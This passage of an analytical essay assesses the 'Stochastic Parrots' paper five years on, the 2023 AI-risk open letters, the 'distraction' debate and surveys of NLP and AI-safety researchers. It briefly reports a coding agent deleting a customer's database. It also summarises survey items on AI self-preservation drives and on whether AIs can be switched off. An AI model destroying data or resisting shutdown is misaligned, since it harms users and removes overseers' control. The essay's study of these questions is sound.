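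OpenAI, by contrast, gave no details of the training data, hardware or computing power in its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, however, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to document energy use. This is close to what Bender and her co-authors wanted, but many other people had asked for similar rules, so we can only presume that the paper had an influence. The same is true of the growth of bias audits, though "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" expressed some skepticism about them. It warned that auditors often rely on automated toxicity detectors, which can wrongly flag sentences simply because they mention a minority group.

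The paper and the firings also affected scholars outside computer science. A co-author of the book *Data Feminism* wrote in Startwords that they had shaken her confidence in using data science for social change, and asked whether language models were too compromised for humanities scholars to use.

### The early critics

Lissack (2021), in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, responded to a circulating draft of the paper. Lissack, a philosopher of science, praised the draft for raising the risks of text that only looks like coherent thought. He objected that it presented advocacy as research and listed drawbacks without weighing benefits. He also set out twelve assumptions that he thought the argument needed, including that fairness depends on what happens to the worst-off and that there are curators wise enough to choose the right training text.

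Lissack had a point about benefits. The published version discusses automatic captions for deaf people, but mainly to argue that developers could improve them without ever-larger language models. His question about who would choose the curators was also good. The paper uses the example of the 400 banned words to show that bad filtering silences people, but it does not say who should have the power to do it better. Lissack went too far, however, when he compared the paper to the work of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who made up his data, because one-sided use of real studies is a much smaller fault.

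Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, argued in January 2021 that the paper was wrong to focus on model size, because most of the dangers it described had little to do with size. The paper's own evidence supports him, since it reports harmful biases in BERT, which had about one five-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Larger models do use more energy and memorize more text, but keeping models small would not have prevented these biases.

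### Did the metaphor hold AI ethics back?

Gyges later argued in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the phrase "stochastic parrots" damaged the cause it was supposed to serve. Gyges describes the paper as two papers combined, one raising valid ethical concerns and the other making a false claim about meaning. According to Gyges, the second gives people a technical-sounding excuse to ignore harms that AI does *because* it works. Students can have chatbots write their essays only because the essays are passable. Governments using language models to spy on minorities are a concern only if the models are good at it. Critics who say the models are no good will also lose the trust of anyone who has tried one.

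This is unfair to much of the paper. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about automated term papers and extremist propaganda, and neither would be a threat if GPT-3 could not write convincingly. It is fairer to some later uses of the phrase. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. The comparison has some basis in next-token prediction, which doesn't reward truth. But unlike a Magic 8 Ball, models also improve with training on programs and mathematical answers that a computer can check. A listener who believed the comparison would badly underestimate what these systems can do.

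It is less clear whether the metaphor made AI ethics researchers neglect capable systems. Gyges offers a plausible mechanism but no measurements, and many researchers who like the phrase have kept studying surveillance, labour and bias in systems that work.

Bender and her co-authors have replied several times. In the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview, Bender said she had in mind the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, not the bird, which undoubtedly has an inner life. She disliked how people had turned the phrase into an insult, first to AI systems and then to other people. She also objected to a tweet in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called himself a stochastic parrot and added "and so r u", because she thought it belittled human beings to make the machines look better.

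Bender returned to the subject in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on June 30, 2026. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said that the phrase was never a label for all AI, only for language models that generate text, and that the original paper covered much more than the meme. Both points are correct, but they don't answer Gyges's objection that the argument, like the octopus one, covers only systems trained purely to predict text, which today's assistants are not.

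In March, Mitchell had made a similar clarification in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), describing the phrase as a name for a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent. Having a name for this mistake is useful, but the 2021 definition claimed much more. One can accept that fluency doesn't prove understanding and still doubt that a model writes "without any reference to meaning". The case for capable AI also now rests less on fluency than on tests with checkable answers.

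The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) has defended the definition line by line. He concedes that training data is full of people sharing their thoughts with listeners, but argues that it preserves only the surface of this, not the intent. He reads "any model of the world" as a claim about the state of the actual world, which a model can access only through more text. Under this reading, experiments like the one with Othello don't refute the definition, but the claim is also weaker than it sounds. Salvaggio found it hardest to accept that the text is generated without a model of the reader, because companies spend so much effort adjusting their chatbots to an imagined reader.

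Earlier in 2026 he had stopped using the metaphor for agents, which now sometimes direct copies of themselves, and had tried "stochastic flocks" instead. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he explains that while defending "parrots" to a room of people who design agents, he realized that many stop listening once they hear the phrase. He argues that serious criticism of AI never depended on its being useless. If someone finds a coding agent helpful but is willing to hear about hidden labour or environmental harm, he says, trying to convince them that it doesn't work is "extremely counter-productive".

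Bender told Salvaggio that hostility to the metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny", and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. He agreed about the misogyny. They may well be right, given how much abuse Bender and her co-authors have received, but pointing to misogyny explains the tone of the attacks better than it answers the arguments against the metaphor.

### The warnings after five years

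The warning about synthetic text has held up best. Bender has said she and her co-authors felt they were on "thin ice" with it, because in late 2020 most language models did not write anything for people to read. They worked inside other software, such as transcription programs, where they helped choose between similar-sounding words. Two years later ChatGPT was writing for millions of people. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. There is much less public evidence of extremists using generated text to invent sympathizers and attract recruits.

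Gaps in accountability have proved easier to fix than the paper suggested. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the company responsible for the text whether or not the chatbot understood it.

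On energy, Dean was right about the most striking number but wrong about the trend. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that the search for a better network design had emitted about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Strubell's team had estimated 284, partly because they assumed Google had used a much larger model than it did. But Patterson's team also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes. The parrots paper had added that running a model could eventually use more energy than training it, a good guess about products that millions of people use every day. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, mostly for work other than AI, and expects their consumption to more than double by 2030. Gebru is still making the environmental case, and says in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit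 Gebru)*, a podcast episode from November (Duran, 2026), that the data centres aren't really necessary.

Bias has become harder to see. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how language models judged speakers of African American English. Compared with speakers of standard American English, the models matched them with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical trials. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, models trained with human feedback gave mostly favourable descriptions. The training seems to have hidden the prejudice more than removed it. Memorized data also remains a risk. In 2023 Carlini and others made ChatGPT print thousands of passages from its training text, some with personal details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

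Two expectations in "Stochastic Parrots" have held up poorly. The paper doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language, but companies now release new models several times a year and connect them to web search. It also doubted that Maldivians would benefit from large models, but in 2022 Google Translate used one to add their language, Dhivehi, though Google admitted that the quality was imperfect. The model had learned Dhivehi from text in that language alone, without translated examples, which is the kind of training on form that the paper said could not lead to understanding.

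The complaint about misdirected research is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows what the field would have achieved with the same money and smaller datasets. But the research that "Stochastic Parrots" warned was leading down "the garden path" produced systems that write working software and solve competition mathematics. If these systems still lack understanding in Bender's sense, then those tasks can be done without it.

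"Stochastic Parrots" also largely omits a kind of harm that matters for AI safety, which occurs when a computer carries out a model's text as a command. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database this way. Almost every danger in the paper requires a person to read a model's text and believe it, or an institution to use a model's judgment.

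## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in a footnote as evidence of the dangers of AI. The paper's authors opposed the campaign and objected within days, and over the following months the distraction charge became a standard reply to warnings of extinction. The charge is partly a claim about how people and institutions divide their attention, so researchers can test it, and some have.

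### The pause letter and the reply from the "parrots" authors

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. It also called for dedicated regulators, independent audits, watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no major lab paused.

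The letter described current systems as "human-competitive" and warned of "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could reliably control, which is close to the opposite of claiming that AI merely imitates. But the first dangers it listed were machine-made propaganda and the loss of jobs, neither of which requires a machine with a mind.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported the first objections on March 31. Margaret Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation means only that the cited authors endorse that sentence. Even by that standard the footnote was a mistake, because the sentence was about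 the risks of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had warned of serious risks while denying that language models understand anything.

In a joint statement the same day, the paper's listed authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but complained that talk of digital minds overshadowed those proposals and encouraged people to imagine a sentient being behind synthetic text. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. They used the imitation claim mainly to warn against attributing too much to AI systems, and did not separately argue that more capable systems would stay under control.

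Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another of the cited researchers, objected for a different reason. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, for example by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". On this view, present harms can contribute to an existential catastrophe, so the choice between the two kinds of risk is partly a false one. The argument does not depend on whether AI understands anything.

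### The extinction statement and *Nature*'s editorial

On May 30, 2023, a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy and made no claim about minds or understanding, so people who disagreed on those questions could sign it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible AI research after it dismissed Gebru, also signed.

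The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. This reassured few critics, because the one-sentence statement itself mentioned only extinction.

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote the reply that relied most on the imitation claim, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that language models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason", and called the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity a fantasy. They listed wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography as the real threats.

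Bender (2023) connected the imitation claim to the distraction charge in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, given to a committee of the US House of Representatives in October. She said that people who forget that they supply the meaning of a chatbot's text themselves can end up "concerned with fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms".

This explains well how someone like Blake Lemoine came to worry about a chatbot, but it doesn't explain the extinction statement well. Stuart Russell signed that statement, and his argument about competence is meant to hold even if the machine has no inner life. Bender described existential risk to the committee as the idea that AI "might become sentient and turn on us", which leaves out Russell's argument.

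She also called such talk a "deflection", because it blames the technology for harm that people choose to cause. That objection would be fair against a company that treated disaster as nobody's fault, but the pause letter asked labs to stop what they were doing and governments to make the labs liable.

In June, *Nature* published its editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main arguments in the editorial. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, pushes nations into a race and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that the doomsday story lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Neither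 argument depends on the claim that AI merely imitates. These side effects could occur even if AI really might kill everyone, but they would then be a poor reason to stop discussing that risk.

The philosopher Huw Price made roughly this reply in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price thought even that rate would be a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the human species. He accepted that leading scientists disagree about AI, but if they do, the editors of *Nature* could not have been certain enough to dismiss the danger.

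By this principle, the imitation claim would justify setting aside the risk of extinction only if it implied that extinction is extremely improbable. Only its least supported version, that current methods can never produce dangerous competence, could imply this. A critic can still reasonably reply that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, and that institutions would be paralyzed if they acted on every disaster experts could not rule out. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

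Suspicion about companies' motives also applies to both sides of the debate. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and in November 2023 Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Meta had at least as much reason to avoid strict rules on future models as its rivals had to exaggerate those models' power, so motives on either side are weak evidence about the risk.

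### Longtermism and "TESCREAL"

The "parrots" authors also blamed the pause letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that our actions' effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later widened this criticism to a group of overlapping movements, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their project page, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the pursuit of human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics and argues that its supporters use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

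In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. But it lumps together Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone alive within 30 years has reason to worry even without caring about trillions of unborn people, and a longtermist who doesn't expect that would worry more about climate change. This seems right. The history of an idea may explain its appeal, but critics would still need to show that the danger isn't real.

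### What the distraction charge predicts

A testable version of the charge is that when attention to existential risk rises, present harms get less attention or money than they otherwise would have. This could be true even if attention to both rose, because attention to present harms might have risen more otherwise. The effect could also differ among the public, legislators, journalists and funders.

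Most people who made the charge in 2023 did not explain how the distraction would work. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues did in a *Noema* essay that July, although they were mainly worried about distraction from problems outside AI, such as climate change. They argued that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what matters. That is plausible, but it does not establish which concerns would lose attention. Worry about extinction might displace worry about deepfakes or about something unrelated to AI. It might even lead people to ask what else AI companies are doing wrong.

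Swoboda and colleagues broke the charge into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation, companies that frame the discussion around the future, and politicians who legislate for the future. They asked whether each effect had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the fear of existential risk.

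The paper concluded that the charge of distraction was "largely unsupported", which is fair if it means that those making the charge had not proved it. Some of the paper's evidence against the charge is thin. One example is that Google's chief executive took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, but this shows only how one company reacted to an embarrassment. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute.

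### Experiments on the public

The best direct test of the distraction charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

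The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential threats, one about present harms and one about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

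The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effects on those ratings, compared with the group that read nothing. The adjusted p-value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

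| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

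Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one is statistically significant, and Hoes and Gilardi say the measure used in that study may have confused likelihood with impact. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level. It is the only result that suggests distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Judging from the third study's unadjusted p-value, the true effect on perceived impact could range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments are therefore evidence against a large distraction effect, but they do not rule out a small one.

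Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. At least in 2024, after a year of warnings about extinction, they did not consider present harms the lesser worry.

In a much smaller survey, a student on an AI safety course asked 82 people about policy as well as concern, varying whether the questions about AI safety or those about bias in AI came first. Concern about the two was positively correlated (r = 0.28). People who answered the safety questions first expressed more support for policy against bias, with a standardized effect of 0.23, while answering the bias questions first had no significant effect on support for safety policy. With so few participants, this result could easily be a fluke, but like the Zurich experiments, the survey found no sign of competition between the two issues.

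People on the safety side have sometimes overstated these results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the Zurich study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich news release, Emma Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Reading five headlines is limited exposure compared with months of news coverage. Participants can also give every harm the highest rating, but a legislative committee has to divide limited time among problems.

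### Laws, searches and grants

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety side, looked for signs of distraction in late 2023, starting with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction charge better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk. The organizers had said in advance that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems like bias.

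Grunewald then used Google data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for other topics. His statistical model allowed for general interest in AI, which might drive both. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with the following changes, also in standard deviations:

| Search topic | Estimated change | 95% interval |
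|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

These are five of the 14 topics he tested, and for most of the others he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The negative results for copyright and "AI ethics" give the charge a little support, but copyright is a broad subject, mostly unrelated to AI. Grunewald also assumed that no hidden cause affects searches for both existential risk and the other topic. He admitted that this was probably false and called the evidence weak. Searches for Bender may have risen because journalists quoted her as a critic of the letters, in which case the warnings brought her arguments a larger audience.

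His figures on funding are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. DAIR's Ford grants rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On November 1, the day the UK summit opened, ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms. The fear that attention to existential risk would quickly deprive these organizations of money was therefore wrong. But foundations plan grants many months ahead, and nobody can know what they would have given without the letters.

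### Legislators, journalists and funders

The evidence is weakest on the most important version of the charge, that institutions are distracted. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) concludes that the Zurich result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts that result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

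This possibility is worth taking seriously. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on existential risk, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices. A few well-placed advisers could change what a committee discusses without changing public opinion, and neither a survey nor Google data would detect it. Someone could look for the effect by counting newspaper articles or hours of hearings on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, but it would be hard to separate the letters' influence from ChatGPT's.

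The charge of distraction evidently reached Parliament along with the warnings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

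Extinction warnings may also engage the public too little to distract it much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

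### The opposite charge

One can also accuse the critics who dismissed future risk of weakening support for rules that would have limited present harms too. The overlap between the two sides' demands makes this plausible. The pause letter asked for watermarks, audits and liability. In her testimony seven months later, Bender asked for disclosure of synthetic media, documentation of training data and clear accountability for what systems produce. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan's article in *Time*, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. An alliance for such rules would have been larger if each side had not spent 2023 disputing the other's motives.

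The closest thing to a test case is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that its focus on major models overlooked smaller, specialized systems that might be just as dangerous. His second reason resembles the distraction charge, and it helped to justify having fewer rules.

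But the case only weakly supports the opposite charge. Many technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill on economic grounds, so Newsom might well have vetoed it anyway. The bill targeted disasters such as mass casualties and would have done little about biased hiring software. Newsom also signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms that year, and in 2025 he signed a milder law on the largest models.

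The two sets of goals can also conflict. Some people worried about extinction would prefer that only a few closely watched companies build advanced AI, and critics worried about corporate power have good reason to oppose that. But politicians did not need to settle the dispute about extinction before acting on the goals the two groups shared. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the pause letter with one of their own. They were skeptical of the pause letter's more alarming claims but used the attention it had attracted to press for faster regulation. That October, the Future of Life Institute itself joined Encode Justice, a youth organization, in calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

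## Surveys and citation studies of the divided research field

The open letters made the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety public, but language researchers had started taking sides earlier. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that the whole community "kind of organized themselves for and against" the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and that she left Twitter because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, admired academics on different sides and did not know which side to join. In 2022 a group that included Julian Michael and Sam Bowman surveyed the community, hoping to improve the discussion. Their results help show whether the researchers who thought language models could understand were also the ones who feared AI.

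### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of contested statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The results cover the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 73% were academics, 67% were men and 58% were in the United States. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, so it may overrepresent people who followed the dispute there.

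In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Bender and Koller had argued the opposite. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from sources such as images, a case that Bender and Koller's argument partly allows for. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

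Of the respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have accepted a milder wording. Others objected to talk of AI making decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

Respondents' belief that text-only models could understand was only weakly related, if at all, to their concern about catastrophe. Those who held this belief were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. That correlation was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the link between understanding and catastrophe is not among the 20 strongest correlations that Michael and colleagues list between questions from different parts of the survey,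 the weakest of which is 0.28.

Differences between groups fit the same pattern. Only 37% of women thought a text-only model could understand, compared with 58% of men, yet women were more likely than respondents overall to find a catastrophe plausible (46%). In an analysis of clusters of opinion, fear of catastrophe went with pessimism about the field, such as the view that most of its research is of dubious value, though that cluster explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. Still, some people could reasonably fear AI because it might be very capable, and others because they think it understands nothing and expect people to trust it despite its unreliability, for example in a missile warning system.

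Respondents guessed well how divided their colleagues were about understanding, but they misjudged them badly on other questions:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
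| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

The largest error was about scaling. Critics of ever-larger models may have thought half the field held the extreme view, when few of their colleagues did. Many of those who held it worked at companies, which employed only 22% of the respondents. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that academics saw the industry researchers behind the early work on scaling as outsiders, and that the two groups did not talk much. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student who took the survey at his first conference a few months before ChatGPT came out, remembered dismissing the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence.

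### A successor survey

Nobody seems to have repeated the metasurvey. The nearest successor is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% expected similar future systems to be. More respondents called ants intelligent than said the same of chatbots. Senior researchers were the most skeptical, with 77% disagreeing that current systems were intelligent, while 56% of students agreed.

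Only 36% of respondents ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues take this as a change since the even split of 2022, but the comparison is doubtful because the earlier question was about what some future model could do, and the later one was about existing systems. Leaving an item unticked is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have it. On the same list, 47% did not tick "embodiment", defined as being situated in a physical environment, although ChatGPT has no body.

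The survey had no questions about catastrophe, so it cannot show whether the weak link from 2022 has become stronger. It does offer a clue about AI ethics, because researchers whose goals included documenting or criticizing technology's effects on society were more likely than others to disagree strongly that current systems are intelligent.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025) surveyed experts about AI risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers reflected two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw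 AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The table shows average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
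| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics were fairly close on the two statements about goals and drives, even though the names of the outlooks suggest that the dispute is mainly about whether AI will have goals. They differed much more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system and on how soon AGI might arrive. These results are only suggestive, because the safety column represents about ten people at most, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

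Despite these differences, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% knew "instrumental convergence", the usual term for Bostrom and Russell's argument about self-preservation and resources, only by name or not at all. (The paper's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

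Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing this literature than from rejecting it, but the evidence for that is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The survey also tested the effect of reading in a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. None of the texts clearly changed participants' views. Reading a short text is not the same as knowing a literature, but the result gives little reason to think that skeptics merely lack information.

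The survey mostly compared safety researchers with other machine learning researchers. It had no separate category for AI ethics, so it is better evidence about capability skeptics than about the dispute between the safety and ethics communities.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined who had written papers together in AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching terms came from one list. They found 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers, and only 609 mixed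 papers.

They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. They preferred co-authorship to citations because a citation doesn't reliably show what the person citing a work thought of it, as with the pause letter's footnote to "Stochastic Parrots".

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the total because a collaboration between the communities is included in each community's figure but counted only once in the total. If authors in two groups of about this size had chosen partners at random, roughly half of the collaborations would have stayed inside a group.

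The division is probably real, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests. The method labels authors by the papers they write, so when two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the label "safety" and their collaboration tends to count as internal, which exaggerates the division. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had written papers with terms from both lists.

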